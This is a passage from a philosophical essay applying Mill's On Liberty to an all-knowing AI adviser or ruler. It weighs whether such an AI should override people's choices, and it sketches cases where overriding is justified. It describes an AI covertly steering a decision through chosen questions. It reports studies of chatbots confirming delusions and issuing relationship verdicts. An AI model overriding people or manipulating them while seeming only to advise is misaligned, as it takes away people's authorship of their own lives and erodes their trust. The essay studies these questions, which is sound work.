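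Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. They add that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems and share those solutions. If they regularly did so, the model's central mechanism would fail. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the model, says that compulsory professional training would prevent a complete collapse. It also describes the model's remedy, a temporary moratorium on such AIs followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this remedy is politically infeasible.

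In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and that everyone in it wants the same things. Everyone therefore makes the same effort, so the model has no one like Rosa, or like the old programmer who goes on answering questions because she likes it. Mill thought that a few such people could keep knowledge alive for everyone else, even if most people made no effort, so a model without them can't show that he was wrong.

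### Finding out by living

Some experiments might be necessary whatever the AI knew, because only the person living the life can carry them out. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people test ideas about what is good by trying to live by them. Her main case is Mill's own life. His father, James Mill, brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and he fell into a long depression. Poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him out of it.

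Anderson argues that Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy for his crisis, and that his experience was evidence against it. She says a conception of the good has to give a person a self-understanding that she finds compelling and that explains both her crisis and her recovery. For Mill, this meant accepting that some goods, such as beauty and dignity, rank above others.

An all-knowing AI could have told James Mill at the start how his son's education would end, and told the son which poems to read. Mill's depression would then have been unnecessary as a test of Bentham's theory. However, Anderson's test also requires that the person herself find the theory compelling, and she can't get there just by being told. If the AI had told Mill at fifteen that feeling mattered as much as analysis, he might have believed it without seeing what it meant. He had to read Wordsworth, and perhaps he had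 to be unhappy first. But the AI could have arranged for him to read Wordsworth, and it would have known how he would respond.

Mill did not choose this experiment either. Schliesser notes that Mill's father performed it on him, and compares it with the work of Robert Owen, the manufacturer who ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed his workers well, postponed child labour so that children could go to school, made large profits, and described the village as an experiment that proved his principles. He believed that people could teach the young the best or worst manners "with mathematical precision". Schliesser finds all this very paternalistic, and suggests that *On Liberty* can be read as an attack on its spirit. An AI could set up its own New Lanarks for people who wouldn't take its word, since seeing a good life is often more convincing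 than hearing about one. Such villages would help people understand the AI's advice even if their residents had no freedom.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that some experiences teach a person things she could not have learned in any other way. A woman who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, and it may also change what she cares about. Paul concludes that she can't make the choice in the usual way, by imagining both futures and picking the one she would prefer. An AI could tell Ines that motherhood would suit her. She would no longer have to rely on other mothers' reports, which may not hold for her, but she still wouldn't know what motherhood would be like. Paul suggests that people in this position can choose for the sake of discovering who they will become, and Ines would still have that reason even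 if the AI already knew the result.

Paul's point gives very little support to Mill's social argument, though. If Ines can learn what motherhood is like only by becoming a mother, her neighbours can't learn it by watching her. Paul gives each person a reason to live through things for herself, but a thousand people could do that while living the same way. Rosa's trial was valuable to the town because other people could use the result.

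### Inventing a way of life

Mill's question was about a world with nothing new to be done, but there would still be new things to do even if an AI knew everything. If it knew how every possible game of chess would go, most of them would still be unplayed. Ways of life also have to be started by someone. The first book club became something others could join only after a few people had turned up and read the book.

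The AI could have described the book club before it first met and said how much each member would enjoy it. The town would then have had its book club ten years sooner, but the AI would have invented it, and Rosa, who would otherwise have thought of it, would only have been a member. She would have lost a kind of authorship, the same good that Ines loses when the AI chooses her career. Mill's argument about learning from one another doesn't explain why this good matters.

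The value of a few practices may depend on who began them. A village festival usually commemorates something the villagers did, such as surviving a flood, and a family joke is funny mostly because of the afternoon when someone first made it. The AI could compose a better festival and a funnier joke, but the villagers and the family would have less to celebrate or remember. This is a reason to leave some inventing to people, but it covers a fairly small part of life, since most people don't mind who invented practices such as the weekend.

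### The tailor and the warehouse

Mill compares finding a life that suits a person to finding a coat that fits, which takes either a tailor or a large warehouse to choose from. Custom offers everyone the same life. A free society offers a choice, because people have tried many ways of living and newcomers can look through them. Mill's argument relied on this variety because nobody in his day could work out in advance which life would suit a particular person. An all-knowing AI could, so it could fit each person with a life as a tailor fits a coat.

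Mill thought the same way of life can keep one person's faculties in their best order and crush another's, and that people can no more thrive in one moral climate than all plants can in one physical climate. If he is right, an AI that gave everybody the same life would suit most of them badly. An all-knowing, well-meaning AI would therefore give different people different lives, possibly including ones nobody has tried. Mill complained that his own society offered only a small number of moulds, but such an AI might give a town of 1,000 people 1,000 different lives. The town would then have more variety than any free society has had, even if nobody in it had ever had an original idea.

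People would learn nothing from such variety. Rosa's neighbours could learn from her because the split year might suit them too. But if each life suits only the person living it, people have no reason to copy their neighbours. Seeing how a neighbour lives wouldn't show them the faults in their own lives either, because the AI would already have dealt with those.

An AI could also change people to fit the lives available. Mill describes people who have followed custom for so long that "they have no nature to follow". An AI that had charge of children from birth could raise them to fit ten excellent lives perfectly. If this produced higher scores than 1,000 individual lives, an AI concerned only with the scores would do it. Mill's remark about fit gives no reason against this, because it takes people's natures as given. An objector has to argue that a person's own nature deserves respect even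 when a different one would be easier to please. Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree suggests that he thought so.

### Do today's AIs make people more alike?

Present AIs do not tailor their answers in this way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models, asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, wrote the same one word for word.

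Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low, and they say in the current version of their paper that this baseline is only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed 0.8. Some sameness remains after this correction, since the pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

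Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Asking for something less clichéd made the answers measurably more varied and the most common idea less common, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. People have made the river comparison since the ancient Greeks, so nobody can tell whether the models' ideas are narrower than people's without asking people too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

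Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of a set of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. The models' ratings matched the average human rating less closely on the answers that divided people most. An AI that fitted its answers to individuals would do best on those answers, because it would know what each person prefers.

All this concerns what models write, but Mill worried about what people become. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT produced essays that were much more alike. In a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024), ideas from an AI made individual writers' stories more creative but more similar to one another. By contrast, in an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), people who saw many AI-generated ideas before offering their own came up with more varied ideas as a group, though not better ones.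 The effect may depend on whether the AI supplies a draft or a list of suggestions. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether they lived more alike.

Mill's many centres of improvement have a rough counterpart in work on AIs that learn from the people they advise. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one global AI that pools what people know with several local ones trained on nearby or specialised information. It finds that replacing the local AIs with the global one makes people's learning worse on at least one subject. This is a good reason to want more than one such AI, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has nothing left to learn.

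### Variety for its own sake

Near the end of the chapter, Mill says that people need to see "that it is good there should be differences ...". This sounds like valuing variety for itself, but he adds that some differences may seem to be for the worse, which leaves room for them to be useful. He also argues that resistance to conformity has to start early, because people who live among others like themselves soon become unable to imagine anything else. An AI could describe other lives to them in as much detail as they liked.

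Suppose the AI can give the town either 1,000 very similar lives worth 0.90 each or 1,000 very different ones worth 0.88 each. The similar lives are better by 20 points in total. If people enjoy having unusual neighbours, the 0.88 already includes that pleasure, so anyone who prefers the varied town must think variety has value beyond any benefit to the people who live there.

Many people do seem to think something like this about languages. They are sorry when a language loses its last speaker, and not only because linguists might have learned something from it. They feel this even though people would understand one another better if everyone grew up speaking the same language, and future speakers would not miss the languages they had never heard. The feeling is respectable, but it is hard to say how strong it should be. Few people would raise a child to speak only a dying language, just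 to keep the number of languages up, if that meant a worse life for the child. An AI that cared about variety in this way could reasonably use it to choose between towns that were about equally good. It would need a far stronger reason to give Ines a worse life because the town already had enough nurses.

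## Are these goods safe if the AI only advises?

If the AI only advised Ines, it would tell her that nursing scores 80 and boat-building 70, and she could still choose boat-building. Mill's harm principle permits such an adviser. But Mill also thought that people develop their faculties only by using them, and that a life is better for being one's own. Someone who is free to refuse advice but never does might lose both goods, even though nobody compels them.

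### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote *Nudge*, has long argued for steering people towards better choices without forbidding worse ones. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he applies this idea to AI-powered "choice engines", which he argues can help people overcome poor information and biases while respecting their autonomy and dignity. He treats Mill and Hayek as the defining defenders of free choice and stresses their epistemic arguments.

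In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein had described choice engines, which ask a person about herself and what she likes, then recommend one or more options. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. Sunstein tried this by telling ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs. It suggested eight breeds, and he, knowing a lot about dogs, thought the answer matched his tastes almost perfectly.

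His main argument for choice engines is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it, who need the help. A study he cites found that car buyers value a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents, but some buyers count their fuel costs carefully. A label or a law treats everyone alike, whereas a choice engine could show the fuel bill only to buyers who ignore it.

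Some choice engines do more than advise. Sunstein says a moderately paternalistic one might put extra clicks and "are you sure?" questions in front of a bad pension plan, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan but the best. He favours a good deal of freedom of choice, but in 2024 he called it "only a presumption" and said strong evidence that people were harming their future selves could overcome it. An all-knowing AI would have any such evidence, so on this view it might have good reason to decide for people instead of advising them.

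In the later paper, Sunstein connects freedom of choice with autonomy and dignity, which don't depend on the chooser knowing best. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of his book *On Liberalism*, quotes him considering the view that people should be "free to choose, even if they do not choose wisely". Autonomy and dignity are much better reasons for an all-knowing AI to remain an adviser.

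### Keeping the options and losing the judgement

Brendan McCord replied to Sunstein in *Brave New Nudge*. McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, which published the reply and supports people building AI for human flourishing. He accepts that a choice engine may find someone a better car than she would have found herself, and thinks its greatest danger is that it works. He quotes Sunstein's remark that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic but the music is romantic, and complains that Sunstein then considers only the words. McCord finds the romantic side in Mill's passage about faculties that people exercise only by choosing.

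McCord separates agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which for him means being the author of the standards one uses to judge options. A choice engine can increase agency while reducing autonomy. Someone who takes its advice on one car loses almost nothing. If she takes its advice on everything important for ten years, she can still refuse it, but McCord argues that she will have lost the judgement that would make refusing meaningful. He compares the engine to the mild guardian power that Tocqueville feared.

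McCord also worries about the standard the engines would follow. Sunstein wants them to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. If Ines would rather eat out now than have a bigger pension, somebody has to decide whether this is a bias or a preference, and McCord says it will be the engine. Her wants and its recommendations will then converge over the years, and the change will feel to her like self-improvement.

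Sunstein's 2024 paper gives this some support. He grants that a man might see himself next year as a different person who has a weaker claim on his concern, but says he will assume this is a mistake. An engine built on that assumption would favor one answer to a question of value before Ines had told it anything.

This worry mostly disappears with an all-knowing AI, because we have assumed that it knows what makes a life go well, including how much a person should care about her old age. If Ines's wants move towards the AI's standard, she is coming to want what is good for her. The worry remains where there is no right answer, as in Chang's cases of two careers that are on a par.

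### Does following advice make people need more of it?

McCord describes a feedback loop that he calls a ratchet. The more the engine outperforms a person's own judgement, the more reason she has to defer to it. Deferring gives her less practice, so the engine outperforms her by more, and she has still more reason to defer.

Suppose Ines makes 85 good decisions out of every 100 when she is in practice, but would make only 65 after years of following advice. The table compares her results when she decides alone and when she follows one of two AIs.

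| | Ines in practice (85 good decisions) | Ines out of practice (65 good decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary AI (80 good decisions) | Better alone, by 5 | Better following the AI, by 15 |
| An AI that never errs (100 good decisions) | Better following the AI, by 15 | Better following the AI, by 35 |

With the ordinary AI, Ines should begin by deciding for herself. But following advice is less work, and if she does it for a few years because she is tired, her judgement will decline until the AI really is the better judge and following it makes sense. She will then make 80 good decisions where she used to make 85, and she can recover only by making bad decisions for a while.

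An AI that never errs gives better advice than Ines's own judgement, however good that is. As far as results go, deferring to it is therefore reasonable from the first day and stays reasonable. But deferring still gives her less practice. The people who copied correct answers to fractions did worse later, just as those who copied a chatbot's doubtful algebra did. She can avoid some of this loss by asking the AI to explain its advice, or by doing the exercises it sets her.

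Less practice then makes deference even more reasonable, because choosing independence now means making 35 fewer good decisions in every 100, up from 15. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about results, because she was going to defer anyway. But suppose Ines values running her own life as much as 20 extra good decisions in every 100. At 28 she would choose independence. If she then leans on the AI for ten years while her children are small, she may find at 38 that independence means giving up more good decisions than she is willing to, though she values it as much as before.

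McCord adds that once a benign engine has taught people to defer, a manipulative one can exploit them, and that they may not notice what they are losing. He cites Fernandes and colleagues (2025), who found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance with its help. These are good reasons to be careful with today's AIs, but an all-knowing, well-meaning AI would not exploit Ines, and it could tell her exactly how far her judgement had slipped.

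### Verdicts, reasons and questions

How much Ines loses depends partly on the kind of advice she gets. Sunstein imagines one engine that labels a car "Best For You" and another that ranks several cars and explains the ranking. He suggests that people might choose between a simple version and one that tells them everything, or that the AI might guess which they would want. He treats this as a design detail, but it would matter a great deal to Mill because it determines which of her faculties Ines has to use.

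| What the AI says to Ines | What the AI has done for her | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Be a nurse." | Gathered the facts, foreseen the results and weighed them | Keep to the decision |
| "Nursing would suit you, because you like being needed and the boatyard is lonely in winter." | Gathered the facts and foreseen the results | Weigh the reasons, decide and keep to the decision |
| "When did you last enjoy a whole day's work?" | Chosen something for her to think about | Observe, gather the facts, foresee, weigh, decide and keep to the decision |

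The adviser that only asks questions leaves Ines the most to do, but also the most room for mistakes. She may misremember her days, or fail to foresee what her back will be like at fifty, and end up with the 70-point life. An adviser that gives reasons is a compromise. It predicts the consequences far better than she can, and leaves her to decide how much the winters matter.

An AI can also deliver a verdict through the reasons it gives and the questions it asks. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy to a theorem in geometry by asking him questions, and for much of the conversation the boy only has to agree. An all-knowing AI would know which questions and reasons would lead Ines to choose nursing. If it chose them for that purpose, she would seem to be weighing the decision, but the AI would already have made it.

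### What people ask of an AI adviser

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an adviser they are free to ignore. They examined 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries.

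The researchers looked for conversations that might lead a person to believe something false, adopt the AI's value judgements, or act against their own values. They couldn't see what happened to people afterwards, so they rated each conversation's potential for these harms from none to severe. Severe potential for false beliefs, where the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

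Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common when people talked about their own lives. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

In the conversations that raised concern about value judgements, most people asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI often gave one, calling the partner toxic or narcissistic and saying that they should leave, and few of them argued. Others asked for complete messages to send to a boyfriend or a relative, sometimes with instructions about when to send them. On the researchers' scale, an AI that helps someone clarify her own values and offers several points of view has no potential to distort her value judgements.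 Such an AI is close to the adviser that asks questions.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that someone had acted or judged against her own values, but above average where someone had come to believe something false, presumably because she didn't know it was false. Sharma and colleagues think the high ratings may show the weakness of judging an AI by what pleases people at the time, but also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer.

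Some users who had sent the AI's messages regretted it at once, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me". They may have minded that the words weren't theirs, which would suggest that people want to use their own words. But the messages had often led to rejection or a quarrel, so the senders may have minded only that the words hadn't worked. An all-knowing AI would have written messages that worked, so it is hard to tell from these complaints whether its users would feel the same regret.

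The study has other limits. It covered one company's chatbot and looked at single conversations, so it doesn't show whether people followed the verdicts they asked for. The AI's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. In the rated sample, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say how much of the rise came from changes in the AI and how much from changes in who rated it. They did not test whether anyone's judgement had weakened.

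Sharma and colleagues also don't count a weakened skill as a harm in itself. They say that someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. A lost skill matters to them only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. They say the same of deference, so much of what McCord fears would not count as disempowerment. An all-knowing AI would tell Ines the truth about the world and about what she cares about, and its advice would match her values. But Sharma and colleagues come much closer to Mill when they say that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs.

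### The case for deferring

People can want to defer for good reasons. *The theory and practice of autonomy* (Dworkin, 2008; first published 1988) treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this account, a patient who, on reflection, wants to do whatever her doctor orders can be as autonomous as one who checks every order. If Ines decides that the AI should manage her pension, she is deciding how to run her life, and her later deference follows from that decision.

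Deference also saves effort. Ines can think hard about only a few things at a time, so if the AI takes care of her pension, insurance and boiler, she will have more time to think about whether to marry. Almost everyone already relies on mechanics and accountants this way, and people who insist on understanding everything themselves don't seem to live more thoughtful lives.

Hedoin's *AI and Individuality* quotes the philosopher Carlo Cordasco on using AI in his research. He could sketch an argument and find out in an afternoon, rather than a fortnight, whether the first objections were fatal. He abandoned bad questions sooner because he had put less time into them, so the questions he kept were better. He also thinks his ability to defend a complicated position in conversation may have declined somewhat. This is one man's account of himself, but he seems to have lost some of that ability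 while making better use of his judgment about which questions to pursue.

Hedoin is more worried about people who have neither the habit of thinking hard nor any incentive to acquire it. He expects a minority to benefit while everyone else grows more passive, and McCord makes a similar prediction. If they are right, deferring to the AI will most benefit people who already use their judgement often, because they will find other uses for it.

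This case supports handing over some decisions, because the effort Ines saves goes into the ones she keeps. It gives her no reason to hand over the last one. But if the AI never errs, she has no obvious place to stop. A doctor's authority doesn't extend to boats, whereas the AI would be a better judge than Ines of her pension, her holidays, her job and her husband. She could hand these decisions over one at a time, with a good reason each time, and end up handing over her whole life without ever deciding to.

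### Handing over everything

Mill would not let a man sell himself into slavery, a case in which someone gives up all his freedom at once. Gerald Dworkin calls this the one exception to Mill's ban on paternalism and explains it by the need to preserve the man's ability to make later choices. This gives a narrow reason for interfering with people for the sake of their own freedom.

Dworkin also quotes a passage from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* that suggests a different reason. Mill says people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they make an irrevocable decision now about what will be best for them in the distant future. They are judging before they have the experience, and can't change their minds when it proves them wrong. This reason depends on people not knowing how their choices will turn out, but an all-knowing AI could tell Ines at 28 whether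 she would ever regret a binding promise to obey it. If it told her she never would, the passage would give her no reason to refuse. The argument in *On Liberty* would still give her one, because the promise would end her liberty whether or not she regretted it.

Ines would make no such promise to an adviser. She could follow its advice for twenty years and ignore it the next morning, so she would not have sold herself. Mill accepts that life constantly requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom. Humboldt held that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time, and that either partner should be able to end a marriage by simply declaring the wish to. Mill thinks this view of marriage is too simple, because a husband or wife may have built a life on the promise and there may be children. An AI has no such claim on Ines, so she should be able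 to leave it more easily than she could leave a husband.

A critic like McCord will say that Ines can't really leave, because a woman who has decided nothing for twenty years may be able to refuse the AI's advice but have no idea what to do instead. This seems exaggerated, since people who leave the army, or lose a husband who handled all the money, often learn to manage within a year or two. But they have a hard time first, and unlike Ines, they have to learn.

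Mill would not stop Ines from getting into that position. He opposed laws against selling alcohol, although he knew that drink damages some people's judgement and self-control, so he would be unlikely to forbid her to take too much good advice. He would think worse of her for it, and would feel free to tell her so. In *On Liberty* he describes the individual Jesuit, who has vowed obedience, as the slave of his order, even though a Jesuit can leave.

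Dworkin's account is more favorable to the Jesuit, who may have thought hard about obedience and still want it. But his obedience is autonomous only as long as he can reflect on it and would reconsider if he came to see it differently. The same would be true of Ines. She can ask the AI whether she should keep following its advice, and it will answer correctly, but she still has to consider the answer. If she reaches 50 without ever having asked herself whether she wants to live this way, it will be hard to call the arrangement her own, even though she could have ended it at any time in those twenty-two years.

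## How much welfare should be given up for these goods?

An adviser AI leaves Ines to decide how much her independence is worth, including whether to give up ten points of welfare to build boats. A ruler AI has to decide this itself whenever it considers overriding her. Showing that she would lose something doesn't show that overriding her is wrong, because a dentist also hurts people and is usually right to do so. Mill's critics mostly accept that choosing does people some good, but they deny that it does as much good as he claimed, or that it always outweighs what people lose by choosing badly.

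### The sailor and the shopkeeper

The judge James Fitzjames Stephen made this case in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He accepted that good people differ from one another, but thought Mill had mistaken the variety itself for goodness. A nation in which half the people are sober and the other half are habitual drunkards is more varied than a sober nation, but plainly worse. Similarly, he thought originality meant thinking for oneself, even if one reaches the same conclusions as everybody else.

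Mill could accept most of this. He says that a person who weighs a customary life and then picks it has chosen as well as anyone, and he wants people to try different lives mainly because some will turn out to be better. Stephen's example of the drunkards shows that variety can't make up for a bad life, but a town of nurses and boat-builders could still be better than a town of only nurses.

Stephen's more troublesome claim is that restraint and hardship make people vigorous, and that easy comfort destroys their vigor. He doubted that a sailor on active service, coerced by the weather, the enemy and his officers, was any tamer or less original than a London shopkeeper who did as he liked. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), thought that history supported Stephen, since fierce individualists had come from strict Calvinist communities at least as often as from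 tolerant ones. If so, Mill was wrong that genius needs an atmosphere of freedom.

This damages Mill's account of causes, but it does little to support the case for a kind ruler. Bad weather forces a sailor to make decisions all day, and an AI that managed his life well would keep him out of such weather. If Stephen is right, an AI that wanted Ines to be vigorous should make her life harder.

Stephen was a utilitarian too, and he treated liberty as a means. Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that he compared it to a hole in a water pipe, whose proper size depends on what the water is for. He therefore rejected any simple principle and wanted to compare the advantages of liberty and compulsion case by case. He did want law and public opinion to respect privacy scrupulously. He thought regulating love or friendship by force was like using tongs to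 get an eyelash out of somebody's eye. This is an objection only to clumsy interference. An all-knowing AI could intervene delicately, so Stephen's comparison gives it no reason to leave Ines's marriage alone.

### Small prohibitions

In *Against Autonomy*, the American philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, shrink restaurant portions, make people save more and limit how much they can borrow. She argues that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends, and that telling them the facts often doesn't help. Smokers know smoking kills, and most wish they had never started. She would grab the arm of a man about to drink antifreeze that he insists is a sports drink. She thinks many ordinary choices resemble his, and that the only test of an intervention is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological ones.

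Conly takes seriously the version of Mill's argument about individuality that she finds most reasonable, which is that each intervention might do good on its own, but together they might leave people stunted. She replies first that people left alone don't become individuals anyway. She describes Muzafer Sherif's experiment, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a light moved, changed their answers to match a group's, and kept the group's answer when Sherif tested them alone again. She also replies that laws can widen people's lives, as compulsory schooling does and as American courts did when they protected interracial marriage in 1967, before most Americans approved of it.

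She also says that making people save or keeping cigarettes from them doesn't interfere with their basic choices, and that health and solvency are useful for almost any plan of life. This seems right, since things like trans fats shape very few people's characters.

Conly concedes that deciding is a skill that improves with practice. Someone who has only played poker for plastic chips, for example, will be helpless at a high-stakes table. But she thinks that people can't become very good at deciding, and that some lessons come too late to be useful. She also borrows Aristotle's view that people learn to act well by being made to do it, so restricting some choices may improve the others.

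Sherif's result is weaker than Conly needs, since following a group is sensible when nobody can see the right answer. A tendency to conform is also no reason to add compulsion. Her other replies work well for a handful of laws, but her position loses two of its limits when applied to an all-knowing AI. A law treats everyone alike, and she admits that a sensible ban on jumping canyons would have ruined the career of the motorcycle stuntman Evel Knievel. An AI could let Knievel jump and stop everyone else. This removes a real drawback of paternalism, and with it one reason for keeping interventions few. Conly also reassures her readers that these weaknesses of reasoning can't justify giving one group power over another because everybody shares them, but the AI does not share them.

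Conly's third limit protects Ines. Conly would force people only to take the means to their own goals, and Ines's goal is to build boats. Her argument therefore doesn't support ordering Ines into nursing unless nursing would get Ines what she wants in the long run. Jason Hanna, another American philosopher, goes further in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). He holds that people may intervene whenever this serves a person's interests and doesn't wrong anybody else. His rule might allow ordering Ines into nursing, depending on how much of her interest lies in choosing her own career.

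### A hundred overrides

Suppose the AI could improve 100 of Ines's decisions by overriding her, and each override would add 1 unit to her welfare. If the AI makes *n* overrides, she also loses a total of 0.02 × *n*² units of development, measured on the same scale as welfare.

A single override gains Ines 1 unit and loses her 0.02. An AI that judged each override as if it were the only one would therefore approve all 100 and expect her to end up 98 units better off, when in fact she would end up 100 units worse off.

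| Overrides | Welfare gained | Development lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | +0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | +12.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The mistake is to ignore the overrides that have already happened. The first override leaves Ines with 99 decisions to make herself, while the hundredth leaves her with none. The 25th loses 0.02 × (25² − 24²), or 0.98, slightly less than it gains. The 26th loses 1.02, which is more than it gains. An AI that counted Ines's development as part of her good would therefore stop at 25 and let her get the other 75 decisions wrong. Because it knows everything, it also knows what the overrides would do to her in total, so its knowledge can itself be a reason for restraint.

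These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The experiments with fractions and programming show that people can lose practice when an AI does their thinking, but they give no way to convert that loss into welfare. If the total loss were 0.005 × *n*², the loss from all 100 overrides would be 50 units and the AI should make all of them, as it should if the loss were any smaller. Conly can accept the whole calculation and say that, for people as they are, the loss is small.

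How the harm is spread across the overrides matters as much as its total. The example assumes that each override does more harm than the one before. This is plausible for many skills, since someone who plays the piano only on Sundays may keep most of the skill she would have by playing every day. But suppose the first 20 overrides teach Ines to leave everything to the AI, doing 3 units of harm each, and the rest do none. She is then 40 units worse off after 20 overrides and 40 units better off after 100. In this case the AI should take over completely, and stopping at 25 would be one of its worst options.

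### People who would rather not choose

The calculation also assumes that Ines doesn't mind making decisions. Her brother Tomás hates it. He lies awake over which boiler to buy and would happily let the AI run his life. Similarly, a few participants in the experiment by Owens and colleagues gave up money to avoid control.

Mill tells people who "do not desire liberty" only that they can benefit from other people's liberty. He doesn't say that they would enjoy being free, and his principle doesn't require them to try it. If Tomás asks the AI to choose his boiler, his job and his flat, the AI doesn't interfere with him by doing so.

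An AI that refused Tomás's request for the sake of his development would be closer to paternalism. Cholbi argues that a person can be paternalistic by not doing something, for example by withholding information for someone's benefit. A friend who won't tell Tomás which boiler to buy, because he ought to learn to decide, is doing much the same. Mill would allow this because the friend isn't forcing Tomás to do anything, but it is odd to defend someone's independence by ignoring what he asks for.

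Whether the AI should agree to everything depends on why Tomás dislikes deciding. Conly points out that making a choice takes some emotional strength, and that people who aren't used to it can find it frightening. If Tomás dreads deciding because he has had little practice, a good adviser would start him on small decisions. If the dread would never fade, handing decisions over does him more good than it does Ines. Suppose each decision he hands over also spares him 1 unit of worry, so that he gains 2 units each time and loses development at the same rate as she does. He then does best by handing over 50 decisions, which leaves him 50 units better off. So even Tomás should keep half of his decisions, if the loss of development grows the way we assumed.

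### Can a utilitarian ban paternalism outright?

Mill's principle seems far from this kind of weighing, since it allows no exceptions for a large enough gain. But Mill says that he rests the principle on utility, and in the fourth chapter he states it as a claim about weights. He writes that the errors a man makes against advice and warning are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain ...". If that is a claim about results, a single case in which the errors were worse would refute it as a universal rule. In his 1873 *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick disliked much in Stephen but thought that he had the right arguments on this point. Sidgwick thought Mill had forgotten the limits of utilitarian method in seeking absolute maxims.

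Mill's examples also leave the government wide latitude, and Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, finds a significant discrepancy between them and Mill's general statements.

A utilitarian can still defend, as a policy, a flat ban on interfering with people for their own good. Conly reports the philosopher Rolf Sartorius's argument that if most acts of a certain kind are wrong and the exceptions are hard to identify, people do best to forbid the whole kind. Such interference might well fit this description. Conly answers that the same argument could justify banning whole classes of foolish choices, such as buying cigarettes. The argument also depends entirely on the difficulty of telling good interference from bad. That difficulty gives today's governments and AI companies an excellent reason to keep a strict rule, but an all-knowing AI would not have it.

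Another defence uses Mill's doctrine that some pleasures are of a higher kind, and that people who know them wouldn't give them up for any quantity of a lower one. Conly mentions John Gray's suggestion that Mill counted the exercise of choice among these. If he did, no amount of comfort could make up for Ines losing it. But nursing might also bring her higher pleasures, and the AI might sometimes override one choice to protect many later ones. Conly herself says that a paternalist can value liberty as an end and still restrict it in particular cases so that people have more of it overall.

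The best utilitarian case for banning the AI from overriding people rests on how they would feel without a ban. Suppose that merely knowing the AI might step in makes Ines a little less wholehearted about everything she does, which lowers her welfare by 15 units. In the example, overriding her could raise her welfare by at most 12.5 units. So the AI should promise never to override her if it can do so credibly, and it would have excellent reasons to keep its promise. But if one of the 100 overrides would save her life, and is worth 300 units, the promise would lose her far more welfare than it gains, so even this ban has an exception.

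### A right that no gain outweighs

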